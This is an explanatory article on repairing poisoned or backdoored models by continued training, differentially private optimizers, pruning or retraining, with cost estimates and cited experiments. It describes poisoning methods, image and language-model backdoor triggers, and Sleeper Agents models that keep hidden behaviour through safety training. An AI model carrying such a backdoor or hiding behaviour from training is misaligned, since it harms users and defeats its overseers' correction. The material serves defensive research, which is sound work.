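# Removing data poisoning from trained models by continued training, with and without differentially private optimizers

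## Poisoned models, continued training and differentially private optimizers

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attack is practical because developers collect much of their data from places they do not control. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker can leave doctored images on the web for a scraper to collect, or get messages into a company's spam-filter data by emailing its staff.

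If a developer discovers the poison only after training, the damage is already in the model's weights. The surest remedy is to train a new model on clean data, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Training the existing model a little further would take much less, but it may not remove the damage. Differentially private optimizers limit how much any single training example can change a model. Researchers designed them to protect privacy, and their usefulness against poisoning depends heavily on whether the model has already been trained on the poisoned data.

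### A gradient step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. The gradient of the loss on one example has one number per weight and gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Moving the weights a short way in the opposite direction lowers that loss.

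Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and takes a step against the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here g₁ to gₘ are the gradients of the m examples in the batch, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

An example influences the model only through its own term in that sum. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) bases its account of poisoning on this fact. The attacker in the paper can only supply examples whose gradients move the weights in a direction that helps the attack, and cannot edit the weights or tamper with the training procedure.

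### Kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, give the example of SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from labelled messages. The attacker sends spam stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence. After training on it, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and gives legitimate mail a higher spam score. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Steinhardt and colleagues in which changes to just 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even under strong defences. But a fall in test accuracy is easy to notice.

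Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a few chosen inputs without reducing its general accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues mention Venomave, an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system recognizes a particular digit spoken by a particular person. The developer's test recordings are unlikely to include that combination, so the test score looks normal.

Clean-label poison consists of examples whose labels look correct to a human. The term describes the planted examples, whatever the attacker's aim, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same criterion for text: the data must pass a manual check of the label. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues is both clean-label and targeted. To make a model mistake a certain fish for a dog, they start from a photograph of a dog and search for an altered image p that minimizes

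‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β ‖p − b‖²

where b is the dog photograph, t is the fish, and f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image x just before its final layer. The first term moves p close to the fish as the network represents it. The second keeps p looking like the dog, with β setting the balance. A human labels p a dog, correctly. When the model trains on p, its boundary between the two classes shifts to put p on the dog side, and the fish, which sits right beside p, goes over with it.

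The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poisoned image. Test accuracy was 99.5% without the poison and dropped by 0.2% on average with it. However, the setting favoured the attacker. Only the final layer was trainable, and it had more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801), so the model could fit every example. When all layers of another network were trainable, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and worked up to 60% of the time.

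A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears whenever an input contains a trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on data that included extra images of stop signs with a small sticker, mislabelled as speed-limit signs. When the sticker was a yellow square, the detector classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the poisoned images. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

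Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data contained 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

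Some taxonomies, including the one in *Securing AI Systems* (2025), treat backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. In practice, a backdoor's trigger works on inputs that nobody had seen when the attacker planted it, while other targeted attacks fix their inputs in advance. Ordinary test accuracy is nearly useless for measuring either kind of attack, so researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of target or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

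### Continued training and training from scratch

Training from scratch starts from random weights, while continued training starts from the weights of an existing model and applies the same kind of gradient step. Fine-tuning is one form of continued training, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, and some papers use the term re-training. Continued training can take far less computation than training from scratch. Gu and colleagues estimate that training a large image network takes weeks on many graphics processors, while adapting an existing one takes a few hours on a single processor.

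For a poisoned model, the starting point of training matters more than the amount of computation. A new model trained from random weights on clean data has no exposure to the poison. Continued training starts from the poisoned model's weights, and each step changes them only according to the gradients on the new data. If a backdoored model already classifies clean images well, its loss on them is low and the gradients are small. Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in their detector that responded only when the sticker was present. Clean images contain no sticker, so training on them presumably does little to change what those neurons do.

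Continued training can also introduce new poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that included poisoned examples. This planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) began as a standard for publishing statistics from databases of personal records, such as hospital admissions. It requires that the published result hardly depend on whether any one person's record is in the database. In machine learning, the records are usually training examples, and the result is the trained model.

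Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one of them contains a single example that the other lacks and they are otherwise identical. A randomized training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

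The set S can be any collection of outcomes, including "all models that call this fish a dog", so the definition limits how much one planted example can raise the attacker's chance of success. Apart from the small allowance δ, the example can multiply that chance by at most about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, about 2.7 when ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 when ε = 8. The last is a very weak formal guarantee. Yet according to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), deep learning practitioners usually accept any ε up to 10. The guide recommends a δ far below one divided by the number of training examples.

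Attackers can also plant more than one example, which quickly weakens the guarantee. For k changed examples, ε grows to kε and δ grows to k × e^(kε) × δ. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case with k = 20, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, which gives ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the group. Against 250 poisoned documents, a model with ε = 1 per document would have a bound of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. The attack might still fail, but the bound can't show whether it would, so researchers have tested DP optimizers against poisoning by experiment.

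### One step of DP-SGD

A DP optimizer achieves the guarantee by changing the gradient step. DP-SGD is the standard DP optimizer, and in Abadi and colleagues' version, each step works as follows.

1. The optimizer draws a random batch, including each training example with the same small probability.
2. It computes the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
3. It clips each gradient to the clipping norm C. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one stays as it is. In symbols, g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C).
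4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds random Gaussian noise to the sum, with a separate draw for every weight. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size B, which gives a noisy average.
7. It moves the weights against that average, by an amount that the learning rate η sets.

Suppose that the clipping threshold C is 1 and that a batch holds four examples with gradients of length 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 10, the last of them poisoned. In ordinary SGD, the poisoned gradient is about four times as long as the other three combined, so it largely determines the weight update. Clipping reduces its length to 1, the same as the longest clean gradient, but doesn't change its direction, so it still moves the weights where the attacker wants, only less strongly.

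The noise then hides what remains of any one example's contribution, so its size is proportional to C, the most that one example can add to the sum. The optimizer adds noise to every weight, whether or not the batch contains poison. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000 × σ × C, so the useful signal has to come from averaging over large batches and many steps.

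Many developers already clip gradients to keep ordinary training stable, but they generally clip the batch's average gradient. This doesn't limit how much any single example contributes to the average, so it gives no privacy guarantee. Clipping each example's gradient and adding noise also works for optimizers other than SGD, and private versions of two popular ones, Adam and Adagrad, use this method.

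Each step adds to the privacy loss, and privacy accounting adds up the total. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the method of Abadi and colleagues gives ε of about 1.26. An older method gives 9.34 for the same training run, so a reported ε depends partly on the accounting method.

DP optimizers lower accuracy. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) cites a drop from above 95% to below 70% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, when models are trained privately at ε = 8 without public data. Developers therefore often train a model on public data with an ordinary optimizer first and use a DP optimizer only for fine-tuning.

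### What the guarantee covers

In this two-stage practice, the guarantee covers only the data used in the steps taken with the DP optimizer. The definition compares two training runs that differ in one example of that data. When DP-SGD continues the training of an existing model, both runs start from the same weights, so the guarantee does not cover anything that shaped those weights earlier.

The experiments in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) confirm this for privacy. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD gave no guarantee for the pretraining data. Even people whose data appeared in both stages lost the protection, because pretraining had used their gradients without clipping or noise. By the same reasoning, a poisoned example used in training with ordinary SGD had its full effect on the weights, and later steps with DP-SGD do not bring it under the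 guarantee.

### Three situations for the defender

What a defender can hope for from further training depends on where the poison is and how much the defender knows about it.

(a) A clean model is about to be trained further on suspect data. For example, a company might want to update a trustworthy image classifier with freshly scraped pictures. Any poison is not yet in the weights, so the task is prevention. A DP optimizer's guarantee covers the suspect examples in this case, because they are the ones it clips. The well-known re-training experiments by Hong and colleagues started from a clean model and introduced the poison during re-training, so their results are evidence about preventing poisoning but not about removing it from a trained model.

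(b) The model is already poisoned, and the defender has a clean set, meaning data trusted to contain no poison, but knows of no poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a model from an untrustworthy source is in this position. Gu and colleagues retrained the last three layers of their poisoned traffic-sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while one derived from an unpoisoned model scored 70.2% on images with the trigger. Part of the backdoor had survived, although the retraining was limited because it left the earlier layers unchanged.

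(c) The model is already poisoned, and the defender has identified some or all of the poisoned examples. For instance, a developer might learn that one contractor planted them, and still have a list of everything the contractor delivered. The examples whose influence must be removed form the forget set, and all the others form the retain set. The research field of machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if the forget set had never been used. Any poison the defender missed stays in the retain set, and further training on that set reinforces it.

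Situations (b) and (c) require removing poison from a trained model. If a defender runs DP-SGD on clean data to do this, the privacy guarantee covers the clean data, not the poisoned data from earlier training. Clipping also limits the influence of the clean examples that are supposed to repair the model. The noise disturbs both the poisoned and the useful behaviour learned earlier, and the DP guarantee does not establish which will degrade first.

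## Choosing between repair and training from scratch

Training a new model on clean data is the surest remedy for poisoning, but developers have reasons to try repairing the old one first, usually by continued training. The most obvious reason is the cost of a full training run.

### The price of another run

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of training from scratch, covering the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family of language models. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 graphics processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. About 47 of those days went into the base model, which learns from a broad collection of text, and about 9 into post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason step by step.

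Leading companies train far larger models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, nearly 180 times as much as Olmo 3. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the hardware and energy cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Runs have also become longer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models train for more than 100 days, although several large developers no longer publish the figure.

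These costs are lower than the cost of developing the model, because a developer who already has a working recipe can repeat the final training run without repeating the exploration that led to it. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs took about 12% of this kind of spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

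Retraining from scratch may also cost less than the original training run. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year and computing power per dollar about 1.35-fold. If both trends applied to a particular model, matching it a year later would cost roughly a quarter as much. But to get the savings from better algorithms, the developer would have to adopt and test a new training recipe.

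Repairing a poisoned model is worthwhile only if it costs less than training a new one from scratch and produces a model that is safe to use. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the high cost already incurred in training as one reason for repair, but this is a weak reason on its own because the developer has spent that money either way.

### Missing data, running services and hidden poison

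Some defenders could not repeat the training run even with unlimited money. A company that downloads a model and adapts it usually never had the original training data. Ettinger and colleagues describe the same obstacle in research on reinforcement learning, where the leading open benchmarks build on models whose developers have not disclosed the pretraining data. Training code is also scarce, and 80 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025 were released without it. Olmo 3 is an exception, since its developers released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

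The original developer can also lose access to the training data. A licence may expire, web pages may disappear, or the company may have deleted user data to meet its own retention rules. The alternative to repair is then to train a new model on different data, and that model will have different strengths and faults.

Goel and colleagues also point to the need for uninterrupted service. A hospital or bank that relies on a model can't easily do without it for two months. The old model can keep running while the developer trains a replacement, but then the poisoned model stays in use until the replacement is ready, unless an older version can stand in for it. A repair that takes a few days shortens this period. The developer can also start training the replacement at the same time and use the repaired model until the replacement is ready.

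The hardest obstacle is poison that nobody has fully located. Goel and colleagues expect developers of large models to find only a fraction of it, because carefully inspecting a whole dataset is too expensive. A developer might instead inspect a random sample and use the poisoned examples in it to help identify others. How well this works depends on how many poisoned examples the developer has found, how much information each one contains and how subtle the manipulation is. In one of Goel and colleagues' experiments, the defender had 500 identified images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. They cite learning theory results suggesting that the search may be impossible when the identified set is small and the manipulation is hard to detect.

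Training from scratch loses its main advantage when poison remains in the data, because the poison enters the new model too. Goel and colleagues found this in experiments, as did Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) in *Potion*. The developer could pay for a full run and get another backdoored model. Discarding every source that might contain poison would avoid this, but it would also remove many good examples. A repair that uses only a small clean set doesn't need the suspect data.

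### Training the whole model with a DP optimizer

A developer who can't find all the poison could train from scratch with a DP optimizer, which would limit the effect of whatever remains. Hong and colleagues also tested DP-SGD for this purpose. The method greatly reduces the accuracy of large language models.

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the first step, at ε ≤ 2. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a text, it scored 39.1%, compared with 61.0% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On trivia questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8%. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) compare the model's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 1B may not be due to DP-SGD, because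 VaultGemma used the data and older training recipe of the Gemma 2 series.

The ε = 2 guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. The bound can therefore be weaker even for a single planted document.

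Using a DP optimizer only for fine-tuning saves computation but can reduce accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary and private fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 48.3% at ε = 8 and 46.2% at ε = 3. Guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. On news topic classification, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.1% at ε = 8. A repair might lose less accuracy, since the model in these experiments had to learn new tasks and a poisoned model already performs its ordinary task well, but the optimizer's noise could still do some harm.

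### The case for training from scratch

If the developer has removed every poisoned example, training from scratch is guaranteed to eliminate their influence, so the developer doesn't need to test the model for it. After a repair, the developer needs evidence that the repair worked.

Researchers judge repairs against a model trained without the poison. Goel and colleagues ask how much of the poison a defender must identify before a repaired model comes close to matching it, for example by reaching 90% of that model's accuracy on the affected inputs. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) compare repaired and retrained models on test accuracy and on how often the attack still works, and conclude that the unlearning methods they tested currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

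A developer doesn't always have to go back to random weights to get the same assurance. If the poison was only in the post-training data and the developer saved a checkpoint just before that stage, the checkpoint was never exposed to the poison, and the developer can repeat post-training from there on clean data. For Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days. The share was smaller still for EngGPT2, a language model whose training took about 250,000 processor-hours and cost an estimated €500,000. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training used about 4,000 of those hours, or 1.6%. A developer who knows when the poison arrived and has a suitable checkpoint should probably consider this option before attempting a repair.

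### Why 10% of the original compute is a generous budget

A repair that takes more computation than training from scratch has little point, at least when the developer could train from scratch. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore limited each method to 10% of the computation used in the original training or fine-tuning, and also tried 4%, 6% and 8%. Under the 10% limit, an image classifier trained with 100 passes through its data could have ten more. They took the idea of a limit from an unlearning competition that Google ran in 2023. They call the 10% limit "quite generous" because a tenth of the computation for a large modern model still takes a lot of time and money.

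For EngGPT2, a tenth would be 25,000 processor-hours, about six times as much as all of its post-training used. For Grok 4, it would be about $49 million, enough to train Olmo 3 about 18 times at the reported price.

A defender may also need more than one attempt, because repair methods have settings, such as the learning rate, whose best values aren't known in advance. Ettinger and colleagues ran the stages of Olmo 3's post-training several times for this reason, and tried four learning rates in the first stage. If a defender tries four settings and each attempt uses 10% of the original compute, the repair takes 40% of the compute of a new run. A practical method would have to work with much less than 10% per attempt.

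### A worked example

The choice between repair and a new run depends on the chance of success, and also on what happens after a failure. Let one full training run cost 1 unit, and suppose that a new model would be free of the poison. A repair costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability p. A failed repair passes the developer's checks with probability m, in which case the developer releases a poisoned model and suffers a loss L. If the checks catch the failure, the developer trains from scratch after all. The possible outcomes are:

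- The repair works, with probability p, and the total cost is 0.1.
- The repair fails and the checks catch it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − m), and the total cost is 0.1 + 1.
- The repair fails and passes the checks, with probability (1 − p)m, and the total cost is 0.1 + L.

Weighting each cost by its probability gives

expected cost = 0.1 + (1 − p)(1 − m) + (1 − p)mL

The inputs in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose p = 0.5 and L = 5. If the checks miss 5% of failed repairs (m = 0.05), the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.475 + 0.125 = 0.70. This is less than the cost of a new run, so the developer should try the repair. If the checks miss half of the failed repairs (m = 0.5), the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.60, and the developer should train from scratch. The two options cost the same at m = 0.2.

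Reducing the cost of repair would hardly change this result. Even if repair cost nothing, the expected cost at m = 0.5 would be 1.50. A more reliable repair would help, but with checks that poor, p would have to exceed 0.7 before repair had the lower expected cost, compared with only 0.25 at m = 0.05. The choice therefore depends largely on how well the developer can detect a failed repair.

The choice also depends on how large L is relative to the cost of training the model. A loss of $10 million is about 3.6 times the cost of training Olmo 3, but only 2% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. If a backdoor would do the same damage in both models, the case for training from scratch is much stronger for the cheaper one. But the more expensive model probably has more users, so a backdoor in it could do more harm.

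Hidden poison changes the comparison in favour of repair. Suppose that some of the poison is still in the data, so a model trained from scratch has a 20% chance of containing the backdoor undetected. With L = 5, training from scratch then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. The expected cost of trying repair first also rises, to about 1.18 at m = 0.05 and 1.85 at m = 0.5, because the developer trains from scratch on the same data when the checks catch a failed repair. Trying repair first now has the lower expected cost in both cases, provided that the repair's chance of success hasn't changed. That is plausible if the repair uses a separate clean set, but less so if it uses the data that contains the hidden poison.

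If a defender lacks the data or the money for a new training run, the fallback is to withdraw the model. The cost of doing without the model then replaces the 1 in the formula.

### Options in each situation

| Situation | Options that keep the existing model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A clean model is about to be trained on suspect data | Train on the suspect data with a DP optimizer, or leave those data out. Keep a copy of the clean model. | Unnecessary, because the developer can return to the clean copy. |
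| (b) The model is poisoned, and the defender has a clean set but knows of no poisoned examples | Continue training on the clean set and check the result, or go back to a checkpoint from before the poison. | Works if the defender has enough other data to trust. The original data would bring the poison back. |
| (c) The model is poisoned, and the defender has identified some or all of the poisoned examples | Apply an unlearning method, such as noisy gradient descent on the retain set, and check the result, or go back to a checkpoint from before the poison. | The most dependable option if the defender has found all the poison. Unreliable if some remains. |

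## Ordinary continued training on clean data

A defender who has clean data but knows of no poisoned examples can keep training the model on the clean data with an ordinary optimizer. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim, and many developers already do something similar. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 48.1% of respondents relied on third-party models, which they typically fine-tuned for their own purposes. Whether such fine-tuning also removes a backdoor depends on how much it changes the weights that encode the backdoor.

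### The procedure and its settings

The defender starts from the poisoned weights, draws random batches from the clean set and takes ordinary gradient steps. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient + λ × old weights)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if accuracy on other clean examples starts to fall.

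The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can move from their poisoned starting point, so the defender has to set them high enough to remove the backdoor but low enough to preserve the model's useful abilities. The defender can train every layer or only the last few. Training only the last few leaves fewer weights to adjust, which reduces the risk that the model memorizes a small clean set.

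The clean set may consist of inspected examples from the original training data, similar unseen examples, synthetic examples, or data from other sources. Image experiments often assume a clean set about 5% as large as the training set.

These settings are hard to tune because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate.

### A backdoor that clean gradients never touch

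A model with two weights shows how a backdoor can survive any amount of clean training. It takes two input features, x₁ and x₂, and computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A positive output means "dog" and a negative one means "fish". On clean inputs, x₁ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a fish, x₂ is always 0, and the correct output equals x₁. The attacker's trigger sets x₂ to 1. Training on the poison has left w₁ at 1 and set w₂ to 3, so the output for a fish with the trigger is −1 + 3 = 2, which means "dog".

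Let the loss be the squared error, (output − correct output)². Its gradient for the second weight is

2 × (output − correct output) × x₂

Every clean input has x₂ = 0, so this gradient is 0 too. Even if the defender uses a million clean examples or a higher learning rate, w₂ will still be 3.

Weight decay does shrink the second weight, because it acts on all weights regardless of the data. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999, so w₂ falls to about 1.10 after 1,000 steps and 0.15 after 3,000. Decay also shrinks the first weight, but the clean gradients counteract it and keep that weight at about 0.995.

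The backdoor works while w₂ is larger than w₁, which lasts about 1,100 steps. After 1,000 steps the attack success rate is still 100%, although w₂ has shrunk by almost two thirds. The rate drops to zero shortly afterwards, but some of w₂ remains, and later training could increase it again.

Training data that contain the trigger feature and a correct label would remove the backdoor far faster. If the defender trains on inputs with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and a correct output of 0, the gradient for the second weight is 2w₂, and each step multiplies w₂ by 0.8 even without decay. After five steps, w₂ is 0.98, too small for the backdoor to work. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily produce such inputs.

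In real networks, clean inputs usually activate some of the weights that the trigger relies on, so clean training changes those weights to some extent. The size of the change has to be measured experimentally.

### Fine-tuning image classifiers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested repairs using clean data from different sources. They used seven backdoor attacks against image classifiers, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The defender received a clean set 5% as large as the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

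The figures below are for CIFAR-10 and the BadNets attack, which uses a visible patch like those Gu and colleagues put on stop signs. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images followed by attack success rate, both in percent.

| Source of the clean set | Plain fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original data | 88.72 / 1.90 | 90.20 / 1.22 | 86.53 / 0.23 |
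| Images with altered brightness | 88.23 / 1.57 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 86.31 / 0.53 |
| Artificially generated images | 86.19 / 3.23 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 85.04 / 0.29 |
| Images from another dataset | 76.42 / 1.67 | 79.66 / 0.80 | 77.55 / 0.29 |

Plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated this backdoor with every clean set. An attack success rate of 1.90% may not reflect a surviving backdoor, because a classifier that mislabels 11.3% of images, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, would put about 1.3% of images in the attacker's class without any backdoor.

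The source of the clean set mattered much more for accuracy. Plain fine-tuning on images from another dataset, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, gave accuracy 12.3 percentage points lower than fine-tuning on held-back images.

Other attacks, such as Blended, were harder to remove. Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture instead of adding a patch. Wei and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning had difficulty removing it when the clean set came from images the model had already trained on, even though those images preserved accuracy best. Unfamiliar images worked better. They suggest that such images push the weights further from the poisoned starting point, which is plausible because images the model has already learned produce only small gradients. But unfamiliar images didn't help consistently, and against some attacks they made the results more variable.

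A low attack success rate can also come with very poor clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, sharpness-aware fine-tuning on generated images reduced the BadNets attack's success rate to 0.04%, but clean accuracy was only 15.39%. Wei and colleagues propose adjusting the clean images first. For each image, their method searches for a small change that lowers the poisoned model's loss on the correct label, so that the image resembles the model's original training data. In the same test, this raised accuracy to 39.62%, which is still poor. For plain fine-tuning on images from another dataset, it raised accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06%. The adjustment weakened the backdoor in some cases and strengthened it in others, possibly because images closer to the original data also change the weights less.

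### Moving the weights further

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning and feature shift tuning both try to move the model further from its poisoned weights than plain fine-tuning does.

In sharpness-aware fine-tuning, each step begins with a small trial move that raises the loss. The optimizer computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the weights from before the trial move. This favours solutions in which small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. It also usually changes the weights more than ordinary fine-tuning does, because the gradient is larger at a point of higher loss. Feature shift tuning adds a penalty when the last layer's weights stay similar to their poisoned values.

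In the two-weight example, sharpness-aware fine-tuning would not change the planted weight w₂, because its trial move follows the clean gradient, which is zero for w₂. Feature shift tuning would push w₂ down from 3 even though no clean input uses it, because its penalty depends on the weights themselves. In the experiments with held-back images, feature shift tuning did leave the lowest attack success rate of the three methods, but its accuracy was about two points lower than that of plain fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning had a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy than plain fine-tuning, presumably because real clean images activate some of the backdoor's weights.

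The extra movement was not always enough against a harder attack. After sharpness-aware fine-tuning with images from another dataset, the Blended attack still worked on 10.07% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 80.45%.

### Removing neurons before fine-tuning

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, first removes neurons that the backdoor seems to use and then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data. In the two-weight example, the defender would notice that clean inputs never use the second weight and delete it, which would remove the backdoor immediately without reducing accuracy.

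In a real network, the same neuron may contribute to both the backdoor and the ordinary task. According to Dunnett and colleagues, existing pruning methods often fail to identify the right components, and defences based on fine-tuning have generally performed better. But a shortage of clean data harms fine-tuning more than pruning. Unsuitable data also harmed fine-tuning more in experiments by Wei and colleagues. When the clean images came from another dataset, a pruning method called ANP kept 82.74% accuracy and reduced the BadNets attack's success rate to 0.00%, compared with 76.42% and 1.67% for plain fine-tuning. Pruning changes fewer weights, so a poor clean set does less damage to the model.

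Dunnett and colleagues point to another weakness of fine-tuning, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. A repaired model may stop giving the attacker's answer without returning to the correct one. For example, a traffic-sign detector poisoned to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign might classify it as a yield sign after fine-tuning. The repair would be complete by attack success rate, but the sticker would still cause an error, which a defender who tested only for the attacker's chosen class would miss.

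### Training only the last layer

Takano and Nakamura (2025), in *Detoxification of Poisoned Recognition Models by Fine-tuning with Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tried to repair a CIFAR-10 image classifier after a clean-label attack that used no trigger and had reduced its accuracy to 66.48%. Five participants, one of them the attacker, had trained the classifier by federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without showing one another their data.

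The defender had 60 labelled clean images, six per class, and 9,940 images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different categories. The CIFAR-100 images had no suitable labels, so Takano and Nakamura gave each one a flat label, which assigns equal probability to all ten classes. They reason that these images lie between the classes in the network's representation, where the poison has distorted the boundaries. Training the model on these flat labels should move the boundaries back.

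| Training data | Accuracy after training all layers | Accuracy after training the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 labelled images | 70.52% | 76.88% |
| 9,940 images with flat labels | 67.25% | 77.88% |
| Both | 67.54% | 78.01% |

Training only the last layer worked better than training the whole network on every dataset. With so few labelled images, a whole network can easily fit the training data without improving on other data. Takano and Nakamura also argue that the poison mainly disrupts the link between features and labels, which is encoded in the last layer.

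They then replaced each flat label with a weighted average of the 60 clean labels, giving more weight to labels from clean images similar to the unlabelled one. The best of 19 settings raised accuracy to 78.46%, but it was chosen using the same test images as the final score. The paper doesn't report the same classifier's accuracy without poison, so we don't know how much of the damage the repair undid. It also measures only general accuracy, not whether the attacker's intended mistake still occurs.

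Training only the last layer may not have the same advantage against backdoors, because it doesn't change any trigger-specific neurons in earlier layers, such as those in Gu and colleagues' detector. Training could still stop those neurons from affecting the output by changing the weights that connect them to it, but clean images produce little or no gradient for those weights, as in the two-weight example.

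### Ordinary post-training of language models

The clean training that matters most for language models is often done for reasons other than removing poison. If the poison was in the pretraining text, post-training on trustworthy data is already a form of continued training on clean data.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to how well a backdoor can survive continued training. The researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, then applied standard safety training. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, was the most effective countermeasure, especially for smaller models. But the backdoors came from fine-tuning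 on a large amount of malicious data, and an attacker who can only place text on the web cannot fine-tune the model this way.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Afterward they trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

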